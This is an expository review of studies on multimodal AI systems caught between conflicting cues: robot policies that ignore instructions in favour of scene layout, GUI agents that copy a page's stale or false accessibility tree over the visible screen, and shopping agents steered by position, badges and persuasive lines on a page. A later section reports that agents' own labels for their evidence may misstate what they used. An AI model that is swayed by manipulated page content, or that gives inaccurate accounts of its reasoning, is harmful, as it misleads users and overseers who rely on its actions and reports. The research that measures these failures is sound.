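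*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on images alone to test how well it could do without instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with language. On LIBERO, the image-only policy scored 99.6% on Object, 90.2% on Spatial and 86.0% on Long. On Goal, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the version with language.

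They also trained both versions on larger and more varied collections of real robot demonstrations. The loss was 0.13 for the image-only version and 0.08 for the version with language. The paper calls these losses comparable, but the first is over 60% higher, so the instructions probably helped in that case.

These pilots show that a policy can succeed without instructions. The image-only policies were separate models, so the pilots don't show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Lian and colleagues argue that a policy can't learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the image already tells it, because the instruction adds no information. But the formula describes the training data, and more than one policy can fit the same data. In the last row of the table, a policy that chose the task from the instruction alone would do as well as one that used only the image. *When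 Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that in LIBERO, outside the Goal suite, either the scene or the instruction is usually enough to identify the task.

Researchers can also calculate the mutual information from a policy's own actions. *ReSteer* (2026) found this useful mainly for detecting policies that ignore language, as indicated by a value near zero. A high value can come from erratic movements that vary with the instruction without carrying it out, so an experimenter also has to record which task the robot completes.

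### Swapping the instruction

Xie and Alanwar did this in September 2026, in the same paper as the ruled-line experiment. They used the swap described earlier, pairing the starting scene of one LIBERO task with the instruction for another. Each trial ended when the objects satisfied the goal of any task in the suite, or when time ran out. The table shows the results when the swapped instruction kept its original wording.

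| Outcome | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal: completes the instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| LIBERO-Object: completes the instructed task | 0–1% | 28% |
| LIBERO-Object: completes the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| LIBERO-Object: completes neither | At most 3% | 42% |

OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction when only the instruction identified the task, but ignored it when the layout identified the task. The researchers had used a separately trained version of the policy for each suite, so they repeated the test with a single version trained on all four. This version completed the instructed task on 98% of Goal trials and 0% of Object trials.

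However, all ten Goal tasks share a scene, so the policy had seen essentially every combination of scene and instruction during training. The 97% is therefore closer to a single-channel control result than to a cue-conflict result. The Object suite does create a conflict, because it pairs a familiar instruction with the layout of a different task. The policy might have failed these requests because it had never reached for that object in that layout, but lack of skill doesn't explain why it so reliably completed the scene's usual task.

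Xie and Alanwar also degraded the swapped instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, the share of trials on which the policies completed the instructed task fell as follows.

| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or nothing | 10–13% | 7–12% |

In the last row, both policies sometimes succeed on gibberish because they fall back on a default task, as described earlier for OpenVLA-OFT, and that task is sometimes the instructed one. These successes therefore don't show that the policies understood any of the gibberish. Testing only the instruction that matched the default would have made a policy appear to follow instructions perfectly.

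On the Object suite, an unreadable instruction made no difference to OpenVLA-OFT, which still completed the scene's usual task on 97 to 100% of trials. π0.5 completed it on 62 to 72%. The Spatial suite has no valid swaps because its tasks share a goal. With unreadable instructions on that suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 61 to 64% of trials and π0.5 on 76 to 79%.

Blurring the camera images on LIBERO-Goal reduced OpenVLA-OFT's completion of the instructed task from 97% to 11%. A robot needs to see in order to grasp anything, whichever cue it uses to choose the task, so this drop isn't evidence that the policy follows the scene over the instruction.

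Giving a policy opposite requests in the same scene helps reveal whether it is following the instruction or doing what it would have done anyway. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, runs the same situation twice with feasible but mutually exclusive requests, such as turning left and continuing straight. A system that ignores the instruction can't satisfy both. *InstructMove* (2026) shows why a single request can mislead. The policy π0.5 could find a different object in an unchanged scene when given a new description. But when one object stood out, the policy sometimes acted the same way whether the instruction named that object, said only "object", named something absent or was empty.

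Fang and colleagues used less familiar requests. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives LIBERO scenes new instructions for which the policies had few or no demonstrations during fine-tuning. For both the new instruction and the scene's original task, it records whether the gripper touches the target object and whether the robot completes the task.

| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches original task's object | Completes requested task | Completes original task |
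|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

To test whether low success on new tasks reflected a lack of practice, the researchers removed the original task's object from the scenes in one suite. Averaged over the three policies, the share of trials on which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore do some of the tasks they had been failing, and the familiar object had been distracting them. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object on only 31.9% of trials, so distraction explains only part of its failure.

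### Following the words to the wrong place

A simple contest between instruction and scene doesn't explain the 42% of trials on which π0.5 completed neither task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They changed the instruction in simulated scenes from LIBERO-Object and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the usual location of the scene's original target. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training, though it was now elsewhere. A policy that did this would often grasp the wrong object or nothing, and so complete neither task. The instruction would have controlled the movement, but a success rate would count the trial as a failure to follow it.

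Zhang and colleagues then kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials, and the other five policies almost never did.

The researchers used π0.5 to find out why. In this model, the instruction can affect movement by two routes. Information from the instruction can pass to the image positions, where it helps the model locate the named object, and then to the part that generates movements. It can also pass directly to that part. They blocked each route in turn and counted reaches for the moved object, using a stricter criterion that excluded ambiguous cases.

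| Condition | Reaches for the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The route through the image helped the arm find the object, while the direct route pulled it back towards the object's old position. When every object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route hardly mattered, and the policy still reached the target on 199 of 200 trials. Because of this overdetermination, someone who had tested only ordinary scenes would have concluded that the direct route had almost no influence on where the arm went.

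Chen and colleagues found a similar mixture of memory and vision. They labelled 381 simulated trials in which they had changed the instruction or the scene, usually so that the familiar action was no longer correct. π0.5 repeated the original task in 52% of the trials, carried out another training task in 15%, and did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%.

The policy still used vision to guide the arm's movement, but not to correct its choice of object. When the researchers moved a target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. In nine trials, they swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. In all nine, the arm adjusted to the shift but went for the object now in the target's old place.

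These results complicate the question of which channel a robot policy follows. They involve three separate cues: the usual layout of a scene, the remembered place of a named object, and the object's current position. The last two both depend on the instruction. Swapping the instruction puts the first cue in conflict with the other two, but separating those two requires moving the object.

### A tag that the policy did not learn

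The contrast between LIBERO suites fits the idea that policies neglect instructions that add no information. But the suites also differ in their objects, layouts and tasks, and three suites are too few to establish a cause. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to make the instructions redundant deliberately.

They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model twice on the 428 demonstrations of LIBERO-Goal, where policies normally depend on the instruction. In one run, they painted a small square in the corner of every main-camera image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The other run had no squares. The squares identified the task in every frame, so the instruction added no information, as in the last row of the cabinet-and-bottle table. If redundancy were enough to make a policy ignore its instruction, the policy trained with squares should have started to behave like one trained on LIBERO-Object.

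The square had little effect on which task the tagged policy completed. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the tagged policy completed the instructed task on 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the untagged policy. With an unreadable instruction, the tagged policy completed the task indicated by the square on 7 to 8% of trials, not much more than the 3 to 6% on which the untagged policy happened to complete it. Removing the square, or changing it to match the instruction, never changed the results by more than 5 percentage points.

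The trials with an unreadable instruction act as a single-channel control. They show that the policy had not learned to use the square at all, not just that it followed the instruction when the two disagreed. People, by contrast, do learn to use arbitrary signals in cue-recruitment experiments.

This result is a counterexample to the claim that a policy can't learn to depend on an instruction that adds no information. Redundancy allows a policy to neglect a cue but doesn't determine which one. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the policy comes to depend on the cue it can already use when fine-tuning begins. OpenVLA had already learned to use instructions, so they soon accounted for the demonstrations and left little error to reduce by learning to use the squares. In LIBERO-Object, they argue, the layout has the advantage because the vision encoder already represents it.

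The difference between the two policy families also suggests that the final training data alone don't determine how much a policy relies on the instruction. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT both learned from LIBERO demonstrations, but only OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction almost completely on the Object suite. Zhang and colleagues found a related difference among π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, which all derive from the same vision-language model. They measured how strongly an object's name directed attention to that object after they had moved it. π0.5 kept this link between name and object through its general robot training, while the other two had lost it before they were trained on any LIBERO demonstrations.

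The head-start explanation is still a conjecture. The square covered only a sixty-fourth of the image, so the policy may have been unable to learn from it in 15,005 training steps, and the two versions the researchers trained can't rule this out. Training a third version on tagged images without instructions would test this. If that version learned to use the squares, the researchers could reintroduce the instructions and see whether the squares still influenced the policy.

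### Instructions that no robot could carry out

In the swap tests, the instruction names a task that the robot could perform. An instruction can also rest on a false premise, such as a request for an object that isn't there. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies in simulation on 1,413 such instructions in September 2026. Some instructions contradicted themselves, while others mentioned an absent object, described a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. The researchers compared each trial with one that began in the same state with a valid instruction.

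All eight policies completed the original LIBERO task less often after the change, but most still did so on more than half of the trials. π0.5 fell from 94.5% to 77.2%, OpenVLA-OFT from 98.3% to 71.1% and OpenVLA from 78.7% to 22.5%. Self-contradictory instructions barely affected π0.5, which completed the original task on 93.8% of trials with them and 95.0% with valid instructions.

These figures show that policies often proceed despite false premises, but they don't show whether the policies were following the layout or the remaining valid words. The 40 base tasks include some from LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, and others where it does. Comparing results across the suites would help distinguish the two explanations.

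A policy could fail to complete the original task while still attempting it. Hou and colleagues examined failures on tasks that the same policy had completed when given the valid instruction. On average, the arm moved 59 to 74% as far toward the original target as it had in the successful trial. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence". They also report that the first 20 steps of the two trials were similar, but this is weaker evidence because the arm starts from the same position both times and can't move far in 20 steps.

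Prompting the policies to check the premise first didn't reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the premise was false, but its success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted the policy in general. These policies can only output movements, so they can refuse only by stopping or holding back, and ordinary demonstrations do little to teach that.

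### Making the instruction count

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's influence while the robot is running. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, calculates one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

action = a_without + ω·(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the policy would move the arm 2 cm to the left without the instruction and 1 cm to the left with it. The instruction then shifts the movement 1 cm to the right. If ω is 3, that shift is tripled and the result is −2 + 3 × 1 = +1, so the arm moves 1 cm to the right. For π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, setting ω to 1.5 raised the share of trials on which the gripper touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and task success from 13.2% to 16.8%. When a separately trained image-only model supplied the action without language, these figures were 46.3% and 21.7%.

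They also trained a single policy with instructions randomly left out, so that it could supply both actions. In one suite, this reduced the share of trials on which the gripper touched the requested object from 39.3% to 9.5%. The redundancy account would predict this drop, since a policy trained without instructions learns to choose its task from the scene.

Fang and colleagues also tested the version with the separate model on a real Franka arm. π0.5 received 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative task. The method raised the rate of contact with the requested object by an average of 9.4 percentage points and task success by 17.2 points, with ten trials per instruction.

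However, exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction also strengthens its pull towards a remembered place. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on LIBERO-Object scenes with swapped positions, π0.5's success barely changed, at 16.4% compared with 16.6%. Correct reaches for the can of soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Their own method, which strengthens the route through the image and cancels the direct one, raised success in these scenes to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, it lowered success only from 96.7% to 95.2%. All these results are from simulation.

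Other remedies change the training. Lian and colleagues train an image-only branch alongside the main policy and reward actions that make the instruction easier to identify than it is from the image alone. This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark. On a real arm, successful pickups of the requested vegetable rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. The vegetable test is better evidence of instruction following because demonstrations for all four vegetables came from the same scene, whereas success on SimplerEnv could also improve for reasons unrelated to language.

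A more direct approach is to add examples in which the same scene calls for different actions under different instructions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate such examples from existing robot recordings. At points where the robot could have done something else, the researchers asked a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for an alternative instruction and a simple command to start carrying it out. For example, if the robot had turned right into a hallway, the alternative instruction might be to go to the door, and the command "turn left". A small policy trained on such commands then produced a short movement to go with the new instruction. The added examples increase the uncertainty about the action given the image, and the instruction resolves it.

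Glossop and colleagues tested the method on real robots. On 27 navigation instructions in three environments, it improved success by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. With a robot arm, it also doubled success when the scene contained distracting objects, but made little difference when there were none. This supports the redundancy account, because a robot needs the instruction only when the scene allows more than one plausible task. The method produced these gains even though human judges rated only about 70% of the alternative labels as correct.

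Chen and colleagues' training method instead keeps the instruction the same and changes the scene so that a different movement is required, which prevents the policy from relying on a memorised route. In simulation, this raised π0.5's success rate from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places. On a real UR5e arm, successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials, with the same number of demonstrations.

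Their first attempt at such training data for LIBERO-Object failed. They mirrored each scene from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the policy couldn't distinguish the mirrored scene from the original. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, solved the problem. In training examples that separate two cues, as in a cue-conflict test, the model must therefore be able to read the cue it is supposed to use.

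These remedies all concern which task the robot performs. Instructions can also specify how to perform it, and *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that even policies designed to strengthen instruction following don't reliably follow such instructions. The paper suggests that language in current training data may serve mainly as a task label. If so, a policy could pass every swap test by learning which label goes with which task, without learning how the wording should change its movements.

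## Screen against page code, and feature against feature, in computer-using agents

An agent that books flights or fills in forms has to work out what is on the screen before it can act. Many agents receive that information as both a screenshot and the page's structure (its document object model or accessibility tree).

Designers supply both a screenshot and the accessibility tree because each has gaps. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking site with a privacy dialog in front of the page. An agent with only the screenshot recognised the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong places. An agent with only the tree didn't recognise that the dialog blocked the page, and tried to use the controls behind it. CUA Driver, a tool that connects agents to computers, returns the tree and a screenshot together by default. According to *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), this lets the model use the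 pixels when the tree omits or misrepresents a target.

Other agents depend mainly on one channel. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) classifies web agents by whether they work primarily from screenshots, page code or the accessibility tree. The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots for its main tests and reserves the accessibility tree for diagnosis, because the tree's coverage and noise vary between platforms.

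### How the two channels come apart

The structure sometimes lacks descriptions of elements. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the app elements counted as needing a description had none in its newer collection. That figure is an upper limit, since some of those elements are decorative images that need no description.

The structure can also list things that aren't on the screen. Human annotators who re-examined a large collection of Android screens found that 10.6% of the listed elements had no valid visual counterpart, and that 37.4% of the screens had at least one such element.

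A third problem is timing. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) points out that many websites change their content after the page loads, so the structure may not match the current display. Suppose an agent captures the structure, a share price changes, and the agent then takes its screenshot. Both records were accurate when captured, but they show different prices. The agent therefore has two conflicting cues, whereas a missing description would leave it with only one.

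### The Perception-Fusion Gap

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues measured which channel models follow in such conflicts. They used 735 test items, called probes. Of these, 120 concern text on web pages, 60 icons and labels in desktop programs, and 80 controls on phone screens. The other 475 are real or suspected divergences that the researchers did not edit. The edited probes use the paired conditions described at the start.

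Their main measure counts only the probes that a model reads correctly from the screenshot alone:

Perception-Fusion Gap = n_structure / n_read

Here n_read is the number of those probes, and n_structure is the number of them for which the model gives the answer found in the altered structure when it has both channels. The score ranges from 0, for a model that always follows a readable screen, to 1, for a model that always follows the structure. The table shows the results for web text.

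| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Perception-Fusion Gap | Gap after the crop check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| gpt-5.4 | 93% | 0.51 | not run |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 90% | 0.57 | not run |
| gpt-4o | 92% | 0.69 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column reports a check on whether a model might pass the screenshot test by guessing from the rest of the page, without making out the target. The researchers showed the open-weight models only a tight crop of the target, then recalculated the gap using only the probes that a model answered correctly from the crop. The gap changed by at most 0.06, so guessing from context doesn't explain the result.

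Like other single-channel controls, the crop check can't show that the model still reads the target when it has both channels. A model that skipped the picture whenever text was available would get the same score as one that used both, although "fusion" in the measure's name suggests that the model uses both.

### How precise a gap of 0.51 is

For gpt-5.4, 111 of the 120 web-text probes passed the screenshot test, and the model followed the structure on 57 of those. The gap is 57/111, or 0.51. If the probes are independent, a simple 95% interval is

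0.51 ± 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 111) = 0.51 ± 0.09

or about 0.42 to 0.60. The model also followed the structure on all nine of the probes it had misread, which is reasonable when the screen is hard to read. The gap leaves those nine out, which is why it is slightly lower than the 55% of all probes on which gpt-5.4 followed the structure.

The probes aren't fully independent, because they come from only 29 groups, each from one website or task. Probes from the same site share a layout and a style of code. If something about one site makes a model trust its structure, several probes will go the same way together, and four of them will tell the researchers less than four probes from four sites would. With m probes per group and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of roughly

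1 + (m − 1)ρ

If probes from the same group always gave the same result, the 111 probes would count as only 29 independent ones, and the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.69.

To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the intervals by resampling whole groups. For gpt-5.4, the new interval was 0.42 to 0.61, almost the same as the simple one, so the website made little difference to that model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resampling widened the interval from about 0.21 to 0.39 to 0.17 to 0.45. The gap stayed above zero for all seven models. Phone data need the same correction because elements are grouped within screens and screens within apps.

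### Conflicts that nobody edited

One objection is that an edited page is artificial, because no real site shows "Reservations" on a control and stores "Budget Truck" in its code. Zhang and colleagues offer two replies, and the second is much stronger.

First, they compared the edited pairs of strings with 225 pairs that already disagreed on 38 live websites. On five measures of how different two strings are, 93 to 100% of the edited pairs fell within the range that covers most of the natural pairs. But 160 of the 225 natural pairs involve hidden descriptions, which hardly affected the models. How different two strings look is therefore a poor guide to whether a conflict will mislead a model.

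Their second reply was to test the natural conflicts directly. In some, an accessibility label or tooltip differed from the visible text. In others, the values of tickers, clocks and counters were outdated. A third set, from the Android collection, was made up of 114 ghost elements that two people had confirmed were not on the screen. The table shows how often each open-weight model followed the structure.

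| Model | Hidden label or tooltip | Outdated value | Ghost element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2–3% | 38% | 99% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2–8% | 45% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1–2% | 76% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2–5% | 88% | 94% |

A tooltip needn't repeat the text it describes, and the models didn't treat it as a competing reading of that text. But they often copied an outdated price, which looks exactly like a current one. The effect therefore depends on whether the structure appears to give the value the question asks for, not on whether it has been edited.

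The results for outdated values call for some caution because there are only 42 such values, from 11 sites, and the published margins of error treat them as independent. The researchers also created the timing difference by saving the structure, waiting for a fixed delay and then taking the screenshot. The experiment shows what models do with outdated structure, but an agent that captured the structure and screenshot closer together would encounter this problem less often.

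The ghost elements are also a harder test of vision than the web text, because absence is hard to recognise. From the screenshot alone, the models correctly reported that the element was missing only 45 to 77% of the time. When InternVL3-8B had answered correctly, adding the structure changed its answer to "visible" in 93% of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B changed its answer in only 2%, although it was among the models most prone to errors from outdated text. A single score for "reliance on structure" would hide this difference.

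### What the models copy

To find out which part of the structure mattered, Zhang and colleagues took the web-text cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer had followed the structure, and blanked out the conflicting value in the model's input. The answer reverted to the on-screen value in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when they blanked out an equal number of random pieces of the structure. The corresponding rates were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas-7B, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3-8B, so a single copied string accounts for much of the effect, though less in InternVL3-8B. Some of the remaining errors may occur because each false value was real text from elsewhere on the same page and was probably still visible in the screenshot.

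They also used gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a tiny change in the input, to check whether the models had processed the screenshot. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average gradient score for the image was 0.028 when the model followed the structure and 0.034 when it followed the screen. The researchers conclude that the model processes the visual evidence and then overrides it. The scores are weak support for this, because they cover the whole screenshot and could be above zero even if the model never identified the target. The researchers rejected a similar score, the structure's share of the total, because it was almost unrelated to which channel a model followed.

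Pictures and icons gave different results from text. On phone screens, where the structure described an icon, image or switch as a text label, five of the seven models followed the screen 80 to 98% of the time. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano at 42% and OS-Atlas-7B at 40%. OS-Atlas-7B had been trained to operate interfaces by naming items in a list, and the researchers suggest that this taught it to rely on the structure. Their explanation is plausible but rests on one model. On desktop icons, the rate ranged from 2% for OS-Atlas-7B to 77% for gpt-4o, and blanking the conflicting value had almost no effect.

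The models don't use the structure indiscriminately. When the researchers blurred the target beyond recognition and left the structure correct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 54% from the screenshot alone, close to guessing, and 95% with the structure. Relying on the structure is the right policy when the target is unreadable, but the models also rely on it when the screen is clear, which is a mistake.

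Two people who saw both channels followed the false structure only 3% of the time, but they had been asked to pick the on-screen value, while the models got a neutral prompt. Telling gpt-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative cut the rate at which it followed the false structure on web-text probes from 55% to 10%, and its Perception-Fusion Gap fell to 0.05. The people's rate on web-text items was 5%. Much of the difference between people and gpt-5.4 may therefore come from the instructions.

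### From a wrong reading to a wrong click

The next experiments used simple browser tasks and an Android emulator, where each model had to click the element with a given label by choosing its number from a list. The researchers swapped the listed text of two elements but left the picture and coordinates unchanged. Three open-weight models clicked the wrong element in 91 to 100% of these trials, compared with at most 5% when the channels agreed.

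How an agent expresses its action strongly affects how often it follows the structure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 98% of trials when it named an element by its text, 90% when it gave a list number, and 11% when it gave screen coordinates. Coordinates aren't a safe choice for that model, though, because it missed the target 43% of the time even without a conflict. The model also tried to click elements that were in the list but not on the screen, in 84% of trials.

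A single early mistake usually made the whole task fail. In browser tasks of up to six clicks, the models succeeded 77 to 86% of the time when the channels agreed, but 21 to 29% of the time when the channels conflicted at the first step only. When a task needed at least two steps and the model followed the structure at the first, it failed 97 to 100% of the time, even though every later screen was accurate. Some wrong clicks in these tasks can't be undone, so the results don't show how well an agent would recover on a site with a working "back" button.

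Zhang and colleagues then compared three safeguards on four open-weight models. The first was an instruction to trust the screen. The second showed the model a crop of the element it was about to click, asked whether the element matched the goal, and cancelled the click if it didn't. The third made the same check but, after a mismatch, searched the other on-screen elements for one that matched. The table gives the ranges for the browser tasks with swapped text, where a cancelled click counts as a failure.

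| Safeguard | Wrong or cancelled action | Clicks the element named by the structure | Extra model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 93–98% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screen | 95–100% | 92–97% | 0 |
| Check and cancel | 96–100% | 22–38% | 1 |
| Check and search | 56–75% | 28–43% | 1.8–2.0 |

Cancelling prevents many wrong clicks but doesn't complete the task. Searching completes some tasks, but on the crowded Android screens it helped less, leaving 68 to 94% of actions wrong, and took up to 5.5 extra queries. Searching also relies on the listed coordinates being correct.

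The researchers conclude that an instruction corrects a model's answers but not its actions. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because gpt-5.4 gave the corrected answers while smaller open-weight models took the actions. Testing the conclusion would require measuring both answers and actions in the same model.

### Shopping as a contest between features

On a shopping page, the competing cues are usually features of the products. One lamp is cheaper, another has better reviews, and a third is at the top of the page. No choice is correct, so experimenters can't count errors. Instead, they can randomise the features to measure how much each one affects the choice.

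For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock store that showed a model a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, including staplers and washing machines. They shuffled the products and randomly altered their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. In August 2025, they asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product for a typical buyer.

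Randomising the features serves the same purpose as changing one channel at a time. In a real store, a highly rated product may also come from a famous brand and appear near the top of the page, and you can't tell from sales figures alone which of these led people to buy it. When a computer assigns the features at random, each one varies independently of the others, so researchers can separate its effect from theirs.

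A choice model turns the results into weights. It gives each product a score:

score = w₁·(top row) + w₂·ln(price) + w₃·rating + w₄·ln(reviews) + … + c

The omitted terms cover the columns and badges, and c is a constant for each product that absorbs its brand, title and picture. The probability of choosing product j is then

P(j) = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

A computer finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences in score matter, so a feature that all eight products share has no effect. As in the earlier log-odds model for image and text, each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of one product over another.

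GPT-4.1, for example, had a rating weight of 8.3. Raising a product's rating by 0.1 adds 0.83 to its score and multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(0.83), or about 2.3. A product with a 10% chance would go up to about 20%. The model's weight on ln(price) was −1.61, so multiplying the price by exp(0.83 / 1.61), a 67% increase, would cancel the gain from the extra tenth of a star. The table gives the same kind of trade-off for the other features.

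| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The effect of position is the hardest to defend, since the researchers had shuffled the products. The favoured columns also differed by model, with GPT-4.1 strongly favouring the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Position effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, so they don't come only from how the models process images of a page.

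In a simpler control test, the researchers made all eight products identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose that product, but GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 29% of the time. So a feature can get a low weight partly because the model sometimes fails to detect it.

### Agents and people choosing between two products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Their system, ABxLab, edits web pages before the agent receives them. Each agent visited two product pages from the same category and put the "best" product in its cart. The researchers varied which page came first and whether one carried an extra line, such as "This product is a best seller!" The agents received page code without images. Thirty people made 50 choices each between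 the same pairs.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. A negative number means the feature lowered that chance.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Persuasive line | Seen first | Lower price, ratings equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 17 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | −2 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | −9 | 20 |
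| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 | 1 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought whichever product it saw first. For most of the other models, the rating had the largest effect. The most effective persuasive line called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. When ratings and prices were both equal, the persuasive lines had much larger effects, adding 53 to 56 points for the first three models in the table. One of the lines did offer something of real value, a second item free.

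Price affected most models' choices much more when the ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues take this as a sign of a hierarchical rule, in which a model compares ratings first and uses price only to break ties. However, fixed weights would also produce this pattern. Suppose a higher rating adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing a product and a lower price adds 1, while a lower rating or higher price subtracts the same amount. The better-rated product then has a 98% chance of being chosen if it is cheaper and 88% if it is more expensive, a difference of 10 points. With equal ratings, a product's chance is 73% if it is cheaper and 27% if it is more expensive, a difference of 46 points. The weights are the same in both cases, but price changes the probability more when the ratings don't already strongly favor one product.

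A follow-up that varied the size of the price advantage gives better evidence for simple rules. Once one product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little effect. If the agents gave price a fixed weight, the effect should have grown steadily with the price gap.

The agents' choices clearly depended more on these features than people's did. Of the four human effects, only that of the persuasive line was statistically significant. But people did not necessarily choose better. An agent asked for the best product has good reason to prefer the higher rating when it knows nothing about the buyer, and people who clicked carelessly would also show effects near zero. Page order is a fairer test because it carried no information about quality. On that test, several agents did no worse than people in the original trials, although most clearly preferred one position once the ratings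 were equal.

The weights also changed with the instructions. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when a profile described a user who distrusted experts. When it described a user who valued those recommendations highly, the agents almost always followed them and largely disregarded price and rating.

### Changing only the appearance

Cherep and colleagues have since reported that editing product photographs shifts the choices of both vision-language models and people. In January 2026, Yu, Yu and colleagues (*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*) restyled the first item on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR in 48 ways, without changing its content. Four agents could scroll through screenshots of each page and click an item, with 50 trials per version.

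A coloured background raised the item's click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Enlarging its box also increased clicks, while moving the item down the page reduced them, in one case from 18% to zero. Blurring the whole box reduced clicks much more than blurring only the picture, which suggests that the agents mostly used the text. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect.

Some of the results behind these averages are odd. A green background raised GLM-4.1V-9B's click rate from 28% to 77%, but a purple one lowered it to 6%. The design allows close to a thousand comparisons between restyled and original pages, each tested at the 5% level, so dozens would look significant by chance. Patterns that recur across sites and agents are more trustworthy than the result for any single colour.

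### The agent's own account of its evidence

It would take much less work to ask the agent what it used. Zhang and colleagues had each model label its evidence as "pixel", "structure", "both" or "unsure". They report that the frontier model never answered "pixel" when it had followed the structure. But this is a narrow test, and a model that always answered "both" would pass it too, so the result doesn't show that users could tell from the label which answers came from the structure.

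Shopping agents usually explain their choices as they go. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read these explanations and list the features they mentioned. The mentions broadly matched the measured effects, although GPT-4o put many reasons under "other". This match is only on average, so the explanation of any one purchase may still be wrong.

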